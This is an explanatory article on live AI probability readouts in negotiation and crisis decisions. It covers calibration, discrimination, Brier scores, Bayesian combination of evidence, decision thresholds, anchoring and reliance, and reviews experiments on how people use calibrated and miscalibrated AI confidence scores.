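# Live AI probability readouts in negotiation, trading and crisis decisions

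## Live probability readouts and how to judge them

A live probability readout is a numerical estimate of how likely something is, which software displays to a person during a task. Suppose a sales representative is on a video call with a buyer. Software transcribes the call, and while the buyer is still talking about delivery dates, a line at the edge of the representative's screen changes to "70% likely to accept". Companies, researchers and governments have built similar tools to estimate the chance that a speaker is lying, that a price will rise or that an enemy is about to attack.

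Some of these aids display a score or an index instead of a probability. A voice analyser might report a stress level of 62, or a computer model might rate one country's strength against another's. Such a figure may rise and fall with what it is meant to track, but it is not an estimate of how often anything happens. A probability is a stricter claim, because anyone with enough past cases can compare it with how often the event happened.

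### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

One negotiation cannot show whether the 70% was right, because 70% allows for the buyer either accepting or refusing. Testing it takes many calls, to check its calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. In the standard example, given in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, a forecaster's 80% predictions are perfectly calibrated only if the predicted events happen four times out of five. If the sales software is well calibrated, buyers should accept in about 70 of every 100 calls that end with "70%" on the screen.

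A readout can be well calibrated without distinguishing one case from another. Suppose that buyers accept 30% of offers overall. This is the base rate, meaning how common the event is before anyone considers evidence about the particular case. Software that displays "30%" on every call, whatever the buyer says, is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the representative tell an eager buyer from a hopeless one. It lacks discrimination, which is how well a readout separates cases that turn out one way from cases that turn out the other. *Metacognition about the past and future* points out that a person with a steady success rate can likewise state that rate before every trial and be well calibrated on average, without any sense of which trials will go well.

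The Brier score combines both properties in one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. For a readout of 70%, the squared difference is 0.09 if the buyer accepts and 0.49 if the buyer refuses. For the readout that always shows 30%, it is 0.49 in three cases out of ten and 0.09 in the other seven, for a score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21.

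If half the buyers are cool, with a 10% chance of accepting, and half are warm, with a 50% chance, the base rate is still 30%. Three readouts compare as follows.

| Readout | Shown for cool buyers | Shown for warm buyers | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the base rate | 30% | 30% | 0.21 |
| Calibrated and discriminating | 10% | 50% | 0.17 |
| Discriminating but 20 points too high | 30% | 70% | 0.21 |

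The top and bottom rows tie at 0.21 for opposite reasons. *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* describes how to distinguish such cases by splitting the score into miscalibration, discrimination and the uncertainty in the events. The uncertainty is 0.21 in all three rows. Discrimination lowers the score by 0.04 in the second and third rows, and miscalibration raises it by 0.04 in the third. The maker of the third readout can easily fix it by relabelling the numbers, but relabelling would not improve the constant 30% in the top row.

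Discrimination also affects how well people use advice. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked 110 people to watch an animation of coloured dots and pick the most numerous colour. Each person then saw an AI's answer with a confidence score and could revise their own. In four of the five conditions the AI was right 66% of the time, and only the quality of its confidence scores varied. People's final accuracy was 67% when the scores were no higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and 78% when the scores separated the two almost perfectly. People also reached 78% with a fifth AI that was right only 55% of the time but had the same near-perfect separation. Participants saw the correct answer after every trial, so they had a hundred chances to learn how far to trust the scores. A negotiator gets far fewer chances and may wait weeks for each result.

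### Combining the number with other evidence

The representative usually knows something besides the number. Suppose the buyer's office emailed that morning to ask for the new-supplier registration form, and in the representative's experience, buyers who later accept send this request twice as often as buyers who later refuse. A likelihood ratio is how often a signal appears when a claim is true divided by how often it appears when the claim is false, so the request has a likelihood ratio of 2.

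Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, set out the arithmetic for doctors, and it carries over unchanged. Turn the probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiply by the likelihood ratio, and turn the result back into a probability:

new odds = likelihood ratio × old odds

A readout of 70% means odds of 7 to 3. Extra evidence that doubles the odds makes them 14 to 3, which is a probability of 14/17, or about 82%. A rational user who trusts the readout and has this evidence should therefore believe 82%.

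Moving to 82% is right only if the software did not have the email. If it reads the representative's inbox as well as the call, the 70% already reflects the request and should stay where it is, because moving to 82% would count the same email twice. Multiplying is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent once the outcome is fixed. Among buyers who will accept, the request must be no more common when the rest of the readout's evidence is favourable than when it is not, and the same must be true among buyers who will refuse. If the overlap is positive but partial, the right answer typically lies between 70% and 82%, and the user cannot work out where without a list of the readout's inputs.

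The opposite mistake is to ignore one's own evidence because the software is well calibrated. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains that a model is calibrated over the inputs it has, while someone who knows more can place the case in a narrower group, where the frequency may be quite different. At the extreme, the private information reveals the outcome and the model's estimate adds nothing. If the buyer has told the representative in confidence that the contract is signed, 70% is the wrong probability for the representative to use, even though the software is not at fault.

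The effect of independence between warnings is clearest when the event is rare, as an attack is. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) consider a disease that affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI that each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%, and two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. But if the AI reads the same X-ray as the doctor and merely repeats the doctor's flag, the probability stays at 6.5%. Amin and colleagues call treating overlapping evidence as independent "correlation neglect", and they cite experiments in which people do it.

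### When the number justifies acting

A probability does not decide anything until someone sets it against the stakes. Suppose the representative can put a final offer on the table now. If the buyer accepts, that is worth 100 more than continuing to talk; if the buyer refuses, the talks end and the loss is 300. With probability p of acceptance, the expected gain is 100p − 300(1 − p), and it is positive when p exceeds 300/400. In general, act when

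p > loss / (gain + loss)

and here the threshold is 75%. Medical writers have the same rule in other notation: *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* writes it as 1/(1 + benefit/harm).

At 70%, the final offer has an expected value of −20, so the representative should hold it back. The double count raises the estimate to 82%, where the offer appears to be worth about +29, and the representative makes it. The same twelve-point error would have been harmless with a threshold of 50%, since both numbers lie above it. Similarly, a readout that swings from 20% to 60% during a call may look dramatic, but it doesn't affect this decision because both numbers are below the threshold.

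Gains and losses are often hard to quantify in a negotiation, and even harder in a military crisis. Nixon and colleagues suggest reversing the rule in such cases, starting from the probability and asking what the stakes would have to be. At 20%, acting makes sense only if wrongly holding back would do at least four times as much harm as wrongly acting. At 70%, it would have to do at least 43% as much harm. A representative who cannot put a figure on either harm may still be able to judge whether the ratio is that high. The Brier score cannot replace this step because it does not take the user's stakes into account. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* makes the same point for medicine. Two readouts with equal scores can differ greatly in value to someone whose threshold is 75%, depending on where the readouts' errors fall.

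### Anchoring and justified updating

People's estimates tend to move toward a number they see, and sometimes this is a mistake. *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (Collins, 2025) describes Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 experiment, in which participants watched a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 answered 25%, and those who saw 65 answered 45%. The wheel appeared random to the participants, so its number was irrelevant to the question and any influence it had on their answers was an error.

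Anchoring here means staying closer to a number one has seen than its evidential value justifies. A readout with a good record carries information, unlike the spun wheel in the classic anchoring experiment, so moving towards it can be a way of learning from it. Collins objects on these grounds to experimenters who tell participants that an AI is 85% accurate, make it less accurate than that, and then describe those who follow it as biased. The objection seems right, and it also means that movement towards the readout is not by itself evidence of anchoring. To show anchoring, a researcher has to either display a number that carries no information or calculate how far a rational person would have moved and compare.

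The usual measure of movement is the weight of advice, the share of the distance between one's first estimate and the advice that one moves after seeing the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A representative who thought 40%, saw 70% and settled on 55% moved halfway towards the readout, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards advisers whose descriptions suggested low quality, 37% when the descriptions were neutral and 48% when they suggested high quality. Moving halfway is sensible when the two estimates are independent and about equally good, so these people mostly moved too little. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists anchoring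 among the explanations; the anchor in this case is the person's own first estimate.

Weight of advice can mislead when the advice is a probability. Suppose half of all buyers accept, the representative's evidence alone supports 67%, and the readout, from entirely separate evidence, states 70%. Both sources favour acceptance, so together they support 82%, more than either does alone. The correct weight of advice is then nearly 5, on a scale that researchers normally read as running from 0 to 1. A representative who splits the difference at 68% looks moderate but ignores most of the readout's evidence.

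Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, avoided the problem by computing the best possible answer for every trial. Their 89 participants judged the direction of moving dots with seven artificial advisers who differed in accuracy and in the quality of their confidence ratings. Participants relied more on the better advisers but still gave too much weight to their own judgment, even when the experimenters told them how accurate they and the advisers were. The shortfall was worst with the best advisers.

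### Overreliance, underreliance and complementarity

Overreliance is following AI advice when one's own judgment, or a check, would have done better. Underreliance is rejecting or discounting AI advice that would have improved the decision. Both must be judged on the information available at the time. Research often takes the shortcut of counting every accepted wrong recommendation as overreliance, and *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this leads to contradictions. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and a person is right 60% of the time and cannot tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones. The person's best policy is to always follow the AI. Every remaining error is then an accepted wrong recommendation, which the shortcut would count as overreliance even though relying on the AI less would do worse. *Bridging Prediction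 and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) makes a similar point about people who trust their own judgment, whose choices can be right given the odds and still look wrong once the outcome is known.

Guo and colleagues look at cases where the person and the AI disagree, and compare how often the person sides with the AI with how often a rational decision maker would. This isolates the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little. A person who sides with the AI at the right rate can still make worse decisions by following it in the wrong cases. Telling people the AI's true accuracy may correct the rate, but it will not help them pick the right cases.

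Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing other evidence. It concerns how someone reaches a decision, so it can occur even when the decision turns out well. A sales representative who stops asking the buyer questions once the display reads 70% shows automation bias whether or not the sale goes through.

Complementarity, in which a human with AI does better than either alone, is rarer than one might hope. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI and found that people with AI outperformed people alone by an average of 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons where researchers also tested the AI by itself, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone, by an average of 0.35 standard deviations. Results varied widely between experiments, and the analysis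 left out simple predictive models, which are closer to many live readouts. The same researchers' 2024 analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, found the same pattern.

One explanation is double counting. In the model of Amin and colleagues, the effect of AI advice depends on how much of the AI's evidence the person already has. Even a weak AI helps someone who ignores this overlap if the share is under half, but a weak AI makes that person's judgment worse if the share is over half. Suppose the person already has two-thirds of the AI's evidence, and their own evidence is as precise as the background knowledge (precision is the inverse of variance). By their formulas, the AI does harm until its precision reaches two-thirds of the person's, and once it passes about 1.1 times the person's, the AI alone does better than the two together. Complementarity, where the two together do better than either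 alone, exists only in the narrow range between these values. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reaches a related result in a different way: the more the AI's errors correlate with the human's, the better the AI has to be, or the noisier the human, before the AI's signal deserves any weight.

### What an opponent changes

Buyers, unlike dots on a screen, can change their behavior to influence a prediction about them. Willing buyers have a reason to seem reluctant, because a seller who sees a low probability of acceptance may cut the price. Suppose that 40% of buyers who will accept send the supplier form request before the call, compared with 20% of those who will refuse, and that the software has learned this. When no request arrives, it lowers a 70% estimate to 64%. If willing buyers find this out and stop sending the request early, its absence becomes a weak sign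 of willingness. The correct estimate is then about 74%, but the software keeps displaying 64% until somebody retrains it.

Past calibration can also be a poor guide because the record comes from calls in which buyers did not yet know about the software and sellers had no number to act on. Both sides may behave differently once the readout is in use. Zonca and colleagues told their participants that each adviser's performance was stable, which is a reasonable simplification in a laboratory, but an opponent has every reason to disrupt that stability. An opponent can also take advantage of double counting. Amin and colleagues cite theoretical work by Levy and colleagues in which a persuader can fully exploit correlation neglect to manipulate beliefs. If a buyer plants the same hint of a rival bid in an email, in a tone of voice and in small talk, the seller may count one piece of evidence as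 three.

The buyer may also have a display, perhaps showing "60% likely to drop the price". A better estimate then may not get either side a better deal, because the other side's estimates have improved too. A seller who visibly stiffens whenever the number rises also reveals what the display shows.

### What real time changes

A live readout leaves little time for checking. The representative cannot reread the emails or ask a colleague what the software has seen while the buyer waits. Direct evidence on time pressure is limited. In an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues that Collins reviews, people with 25 seconds to decide went against wrong AI advice more often than people with 10, but the effect was barely significant.

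Live readings taken close together also share most of their evidence. If the display has read 70% at three moments in the past minute, the third reading is based on nearly the same words as the first, and it replaces the earlier two. A user who started from even odds and treated them as three independent reports would multiply the odds by 7/3 three times and wrongly arrive at 93%. Users can also misread trends. If a readout already uses all its evidence properly, a climb from 60% to 70% is no reason to expect 80%, because the new reading is, on average, as likely to be too high as too low.

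A representative who acts as soon as the displayed probability passes 75% will often be acting on a random peak. A noisy readout may be well calibrated across all calls as a whole and still be too high at the moments when people act on it, so its maker should test it at those moments.

### Four questions for any readout

One way to judge a readout is to check whether its number is valid. A probability should show good calibration and discrimination when tested on cases like the ones in which people will use it. For a score or an index, higher values should at least be associated with the outcome. Voice stress analysers fail this test when used as lie detectors.

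The validity of a probability readout matters only if people follow it. An evaluation should therefore also measure whether they do, and compare their behavior with what a rational user would do, given what that user already knows.

To show that a readout improves outcomes, a study has to find that people who had it made better deals, profits or decisions than people who didn't. Better estimates aren't enough, because they may leave every decision unchanged if they stay on the same side of the threshold for acting. In a contest, the outcome also depends on how the other side responds.

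Finding out whether an opponent can manipulate the readout requires testing it against someone who knows about it and has a reason to defeat it. A track record from cases without such a person, however long, doesn't show whether an opponent could.

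## Experiments with calibrated and miscalibrated confidence scores

In a contest, a readout can fail because its numbers are poor or because the other side has learned to defeat it. Laboratory experiments can rule out the second cause. Researchers fix how often an AI is right, change only the confidence scores it displays, and measure how the scores affect people's decisions.

### Scores that are ten points too high or too low

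Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and then gave a final answer. People working alone got about 65% of these photos right. Participants were split into three groups of 42. The AI got 70% right in every group, but its confidence scores averaged 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third. The 70% scores were calibrated only in that their average matched the AI's average accuracy. After ten practice photos, participants judged 30 more without learning which answers were correct.

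In a second experiment, with another 126 people, the researchers also told participants before the practice photos whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. During practice, they showed participants whether each answer was right.

| Average score (AI right 70% of the time) | Noticed the bias: no warning / warning | Switched to the AI's answer: no warning / warning | Gain in accuracy, in points: no warning / warning |
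|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 29% / 76% | 40% / 45% | 6.5 / 7.0 |
| 70% | (no bias) | 57% / 59% | 11.9 / 12.5 |
| 80% | 26% / 74% | 70% / 46% | 7.2 / 8.0 |

When people weren't warned, a ten-point bias in the confidence scores, in either direction, lowered their accuracy by about five points, or 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. Most of them thought the scores were appropriate, and they trusted the AI about as much as the group that saw calibrated scores did.

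Participants with the calibrated AI switched to its answer on 27% of the photos it got right (on most of the others, they had already chosen that answer). With the underconfident AI, the figure fell to 17%, so people missed more good advice. With the overconfident AI, it stayed at 27%. The inflated scores made people switch more often, but the extra switches were to wrong answers.

With the warning, about three-quarters of participants recognised the bias, but their accuracy hardly improved. People with the overconfident AI accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones. People with the underconfident AI had reason to rely on it more, because they had learned that it was better than its scores suggested, yet their trust in its predictions fell from 5.0 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale. They seem to have taken the inaccurate scores as a sign that the AI's answers were unreliable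 too.

The example used to explain overconfidence may have contributed to the result. It described an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. People who corrected by that amount would have trusted the AI too little. This cannot explain the result for the underconfident AI, where overcorrecting would have led to too much trust. The comparison between the two experiments is also weaker than the comparisons within each, because Li and colleagues ran them one after the other and did not randomly assign people between them.

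### Confident mistakes on logic puzzles

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a study presented at a 2026 conference, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants again answered alone before they saw the AI's suggestion, which was labelled high, medium or low confidence. The AI was right on ten of the puzzles, while people in a pilot study had solved only about 26% of them, so its advice could help.

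The researchers called a confidence score calibrated if it was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one. The AI's scores were calibrated on eight puzzles, showed the opposite pattern on seven, and were medium on the remaining five. After people saw the AI's advice, their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles (95% confidence interval 18 to 23) and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones (0 to 4).

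This is a large difference, but it does not measure the value of calibration in the usual sense. Answers with a perfectly calibrated score of 80% are still wrong one time in five, and Fregosi and colleagues' definition would count each of those cases as miscalibrated. No real system could put every case in the first set unless it could already identify its wrong answers. The experiment comes closer to testing discrimination, and the 20 points are roughly what people gain when the scores happen to be high for right answers and low for wrong ones.

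The study by Fregosi and colleagues does give good evidence of how strongly people follow stated confidence. When participants started with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one, the odds ratio of switching to keeping their answer was 0.14 when the AI expressed low confidence and 0.46 when it expressed high confidence. When participants started with a wrong answer and the AI gave the right one, they rejected the correction about 6 times as often as they accepted it at low confidence, but only 0.53 times as often at high confidence. Participants also rated confident advice as clearly more useful, while the match between confidence and correctness made only a small difference to their ratings.

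Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order. The two sets contained different puzzles, so some of the gap may reflect a difference in difficulty between the sets.

### Learning to correct a biased score

Ten practice photos are too few to reveal a ten-point bias. An AI that is right 70% of the time would get only about one fewer photo right than an AI that is right 80% of the time, and chance can easily hide that difference. By the usual two-standard-error rule, a user would need to see more than 80 answers marked right or wrong to tell the two apart.

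Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, gave 200 people more practice and a much clearer pattern to learn. On each of 50 trials, participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, saw the AI's answer about which colour had the most dots along with its confidence score, and judged whether the AI was right. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time, and its scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of trials correctly. Participants found out immediately whether each judgment was correct.

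| Type of score | When to believe the AI | Accuracy, first ten trials | Accuracy, last ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Score above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Score above about 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Score above about 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Score below 50% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct scores that were too high or too low, and ended up about as accurate as those with standard scores. The reversed scale, on which high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, was much harder to learn. Over the last 20 trials, 44% of the people who saw it got 60% or less right, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups.

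Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model in which people translate the displayed confidence c into their own estimate v of the chance that the AI is right:

log[v / (1 − v)] = b + w × log[c / (1 − c)]

Here b is baseline trust and w is sensitivity to the score. Someone who takes scores at face value has b = 0 and w = 1. After each trial, the person adjusts b and w in proportion to the difference between v and the outcome, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. At a displayed 50%, the last term is zero, so b alone determines the estimate. According to the fitted values, participants initially read 50% as about 65%. By the end, those with the overconfident AI read it as about 13%, and those with the underconfident AI read it as about 92%.

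A reversed scale requires w to become negative. The people who managed this changed w quickly after errors, especially when the AI was wrong. The others ended with w close to zero, so they had stopped following the misleading score but had not learned to use it in reverse.

These conditions favoured learning. Participants got immediate feedback and had no evidence of their own to weigh against the score, and the bias stayed the same over time and across every kind of case. A negotiation readout might instead be too high for friendly buyers and too low for gruff ones, which is harder to notice because the average can still be right.

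### Why a calibrated score can be hard to use

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, argue that when people have their own sense of how likely something is, an AI's confidence scores must fit with it as well as be calibrated. Suppose sales software gives too much weight to a buyer's friendly tone, and the representative also feels hopeful when the buyer is friendly. The results of 200 calls might look like this:

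| Readout | Representative's feeling | Calls | Buyer accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Doubtful | 80 | 28 (35%) |
| 30% | Hopeful | 20 | 2 (10%) |
| 70% | Doubtful | 20 | 18 (90%) |
| 70% | Hopeful | 80 | 52 (65%) |

The readout is perfectly calibrated, since buyers accept on 30 of the 100 calls marked 30% and on 70 of the 100 marked 70%. The representative's feelings also slightly predict the outcome. Buyers accept on 54 of the 100 calls where the representative is hopeful and 46 of the 100 where the representative is doubtful. But among calls with the same readout, buyers accept less often when the representative is hopeful, because a friendly tone has raised the readout and the rest of the evidence is weaker.

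Now suppose the representative can make the same final offer as before, which gains 100 if accepted and loses 300 if rejected, so it is worth making only when the chance of acceptance is above 75%. The best policy is to make the offer when the readout is 70% and the representative feels doubtful, but hardly anyone would think of doing that. A sensible person who makes the offer when doubtful will also make it when hopeful, and across all 100 calls marked 70% the offer loses 20 on average. That person does best by never making it on these calls, and so misses an average gain of 60 on each of the 20 calls where they feel doubtful.

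Scores are "human-aligned" if the event never becomes less likely when the AI's confidence and the person's confidence both rise, or when one rises and the other stays the same. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez measure the worst violation as the maximum alignment error:

max [P(event | a, h) − P(event | a′, h′)], for all a ≤ a′ and h ≤ h′

where a and a′ are values of the AI's confidence, and h and h′ are values of the person's. In the example the error is 25 points, the drop from 35% to 10% or from 90% to 65%. According to their earlier theoretical work, the loss to a rational person who trusts higher confidence more is proportional to this error.

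One remedy is to recalibrate the scores separately for each level of the person's confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. The representative would first tell the software whether they feel hopeful or doubtful. The software would then replace the 70% with 65% for a hopeful representative and 90% for a doubtful one, and the representative could compare either number directly with the 75% threshold.

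### Testing alignment with a card game

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez recruited 703 people for a card game. In each of 24 rounds, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, stated how confident they were that a randomly drawn card would be red, and guessed its colour. The player then saw the AI's probability and could change both answers. Players gained a point for each correct final guess, lost a point for each wrong one, and received a small cash bonus for their points.

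The researchers calibrated the AI's probabilities in three groups of about 100 people and varied alignment by choosing which cards players saw. In the poorly aligned group, when a pile had more red cards than the AI's probability implied, players tended to see extra black cards, and vice versa. Players' impressions were therefore most misleading when the AI's probability also needed correcting. The maximum alignment error was 0.20 in this group, compared with 0.06 and 0.10 in the two better-aligned groups.

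When players' first guess was not the best one, those in the better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end with the best guess. Better calibration cannot explain this, because the measured calibration error was lowest in the poorly aligned group. The groups also saw different cards, so the AI's number was not the only difference between them. The best score a sensible player could have achieved was nearly the same in every group, but players' actual results differed by more than the theory required, which suggests that something besides the theoretical limit affected them.

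A fourth group gives a cleaner test because it saw cards selected in the same way as the poorly aligned group, but with AI numbers that the researchers had recalibrated using data from 302 of the 703 people. Recalibration lowered the alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12 and slightly raised the rate of best final guesses, by about two points. The evidence for this gain was strong when players had started with the best guess and weak when they had not.

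It also depends on knowing what the person thought before seeing the AI's number. In a randomised experiment, Li, Yang and colleagues (*As Confidence Aligns*, 2025) found that people's self-confidence moves towards the AI's confidence. If a readout stays on the screen throughout a call, the software may never get an independent report of how the representative feels.

### Does calibration change what people do?

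*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that tested calibration with real prediction models. In one, 150 people saw 20 rain forecasts and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people played loan officers, rating how likely they would be to approve a loan before and after they saw the predicted chance of repayment. Some participants saw a neural network's original probabilities, while others saw them after isotonic regression, a standard method that relabels scores without changing their order. Relabelling cut the average calibration error from 8.9 points to 0.8 for rain and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans.

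It made almost no difference to people's trust or to the correlation between the displayed probabilities and their actions. The city photo experiment measured something different, which may explain why the results appear to conflict: there, a ten-point bias had clear effects. A correlation stays the same if every score rises by ten points, because people can follow an inflated number just as closely as an accurate one, so it can miss the kind of harm that Li and colleagues found. With only 30 or 35 people per display type, the experiments could also have missed a modest effect.

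In both experiments, people's actions followed the display more closely when Nizri and colleagues exaggerated the calibrated probabilities than when they showed them unchanged. According to prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people make risky choices, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. With the values Nizri and colleagues used, a displayed 90% feels like about 79%, and a displayed 10% like about 17%. The researchers therefore raised the high probabilities and lowered the low ones so that the number people felt would match the true one.

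That is evidence of influence, but Nizri and colleagues did not show that the decisions were better. Exaggeration has some support from a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues, cited by both Nizri and colleagues and Fregosi and colleagues, in which an AI that overstated its confidence improved people's final accuracy. This could happen if people otherwise give good advice too little weight. But an exaggerated number is dangerous for anyone who uses it in a calculation. Under the correction, a true 70% would appear as more than 80%. A representative who compared that with a threshold of 75% would make the final offer and, on average, be worse off for it.

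### When people and AI do better together

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The losses appeared mainly in decision-making tasks and when the AI alone was better than the person. The combination tended to outperform both when the person was better than the AI. The experiments, published by 2023, varied widely, and the meta-analysis did not establish what a successful combination needs.

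Later experiments suggest that the quality of the confidence scores matters. In the city photo study, people with calibrated scores gained about 12 points over an unaided accuracy of about 65%, which puts them near 77%, above the AI's 70%. The groups with biased scores reached about 72%, so their advantage over the AI was much smaller.

The 2025 dot-counting experiment by Li and Steyvers tested discrimination directly, and they also worked out how much a person could gain from it. An ideal user takes the AI's answer whenever its score implies a better chance of being right than the user's own. If the user is right with probability h on every trial and the AI with probability θ, their accuracy together is

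h[θΦ(r) + (1 − θ)Φ(r + d)] + θ[1 − Φ(r)]

where r = [logit(h) − logit(θ)]/d − d/2. The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and d is the gap between the AI's average scores for right and wrong answers, measured in standard deviations on the logit scale. The first part of the formula covers trials on which the user keeps their own answer, and the second covers trials on which they take the AI's.

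Participants answered correctly about 55% of the time before seeing any advice. Putting that figure into the formula gives the ideal results in the table. Separation is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.50 means the scores carry no information.

| AI accuracy | Separation | Ideal accuracy together | Actual accuracy together |
|---|---|---|---|
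| 66% | 0.50 | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 76% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 77% | 78% |

With uninformative scores, people did barely better than the AI alone. As separation improved, they captured most of the available gain. The last row is the clearest case of complementarity, because the person and the AI were each right only a little over half the time. (Real people can slightly exceed the ideal figure because they have some idea which of their own answers are right, which the formula ignores.)

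The researchers generated these scores themselves. A separation of 0.99 means the AI almost always signals its own mistakes. Li and Steyvers found that separation in real language models and image classifiers varied widely, especially among the language models, and did not always rise with accuracy. A company choosing a readout for its negotiators would therefore have to measure both separation and accuracy.

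## Anchoring on the AI's number and ways of showing less of it

Even a readout with good calibration and discrimination can do harm if people stop weighing other evidence once they see it. Researchers have therefore tried showing the number later, showing it less precisely, and not showing it at all. These remedies make sense if people rely on the number too much, but the experimental evidence on whether people do is mixed.

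### Does more time weaken the anchor?

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, asked 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass or fail a class. For each student, participants saw ten facts, such as past failures and weekly study hours, and a statistical model's prediction of "pass" or "fail". The researchers told participants that the model was 85% accurate and chose 15 practice cases to match that figure. The model was only 66.5% accurate on the data from which they drew the test cases.

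Participants then judged 36 students in four randomly ordered blocks, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, and could not move on early. For eight students, the researchers showed the opposite of a correct AI prediction. Participants disagreed with these reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The fitted increase was about one percentage point per extra second (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.8). For the other 28 students, participants disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time, however long they had.

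Rastogi and colleagues interpret this as anchoring and adjustment. In their view, people start from the AI's answer and move away from it as they think of reasons to, but because this takes effort, they stop too soon when time is short.

The second experiment, with 479 people, tested whether it helps to save the extra time for cases where the AI's confidence was low. The researchers retrained the AI on seven of the ten facts, so participants had three useful facts that the AI lacked. One group worked alone, with 25 seconds per student. The other four groups saw the AI's predictions and had an average of 17.5 seconds per student.

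| Group | Accuracy, all students | Accuracy when the AI was wrong and unsure |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, same time for every student | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, 25 seconds if it was unsure, otherwise 10 | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same times, plus a "low" or "high" confidence label | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Giving people more time when the AI's confidence was low made little difference until the researchers also labelled that confidence. No group saw the label without the varying times, so the label may have caused most of the difference.

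Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the AI was right 60% of the time and its correct predictions raised accuracy about as much as its wrong ones lowered it. The published averages imply that people working alone were right on about 70% of the cases the AI got right and 50% of the cases it got wrong. With the AI's predictions and confidence-based times, but no label, the figures were about 81% and 31%.

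### When following the AI is not a bias

Rastogi and colleagues take the losses on the AI's wrong predictions as evidence of anchoring bias. Collins replies that the researchers had misled participants about the AI's accuracy. Collins also argues that participants could have avoided those losses only by ignoring the AI in exactly the cases where it was wrong, and that they had no sure way to recognise those cases.

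The model that Rastogi and colleagues use to define anchoring helps show what is at issue. It extends the odds calculation for combining evidence by giving each part an exponent:

new odds = (likelihood ratio of own evidence)^α × (likelihood ratio of AI's prediction)^β × (prior odds)^γ

A rational person has all three exponents equal to 1, and someone who anchors on the AI has β above 1. Suppose that passing and failing are equally common, that a student's record favours failure by 4 to 1, and that the AI predicts a pass. If the AI is right 70% of the time, its prediction has a likelihood ratio of 7/3. The odds of a pass are then (7/3)/4, which is a probability of 37%, so the rational answer is "fail". A person with β = 2 squares the 7/3, gets 58% and answers "pass". But an unbiased person who believes the AI is 85% accurate uses a likelihood ratio of 17/3, gets 59% and also answers "pass".

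Rastogi and colleagues measure anchoring by how often people agree with the AI, a measure that cannot distinguish these two people. Collins adds that disagreement is also ambiguous, because people might be adjusting away from the AI's answer, or they might be accepting it unless they notice a clear reason not to. More time would increase disagreement in both cases.

To compare people's answers with the rational one, researchers need to measure what people would conclude without the AI and how accurate they think it is. Researchers also need to know how accurate the AI actually is and how much its evidence overlaps with people's own.

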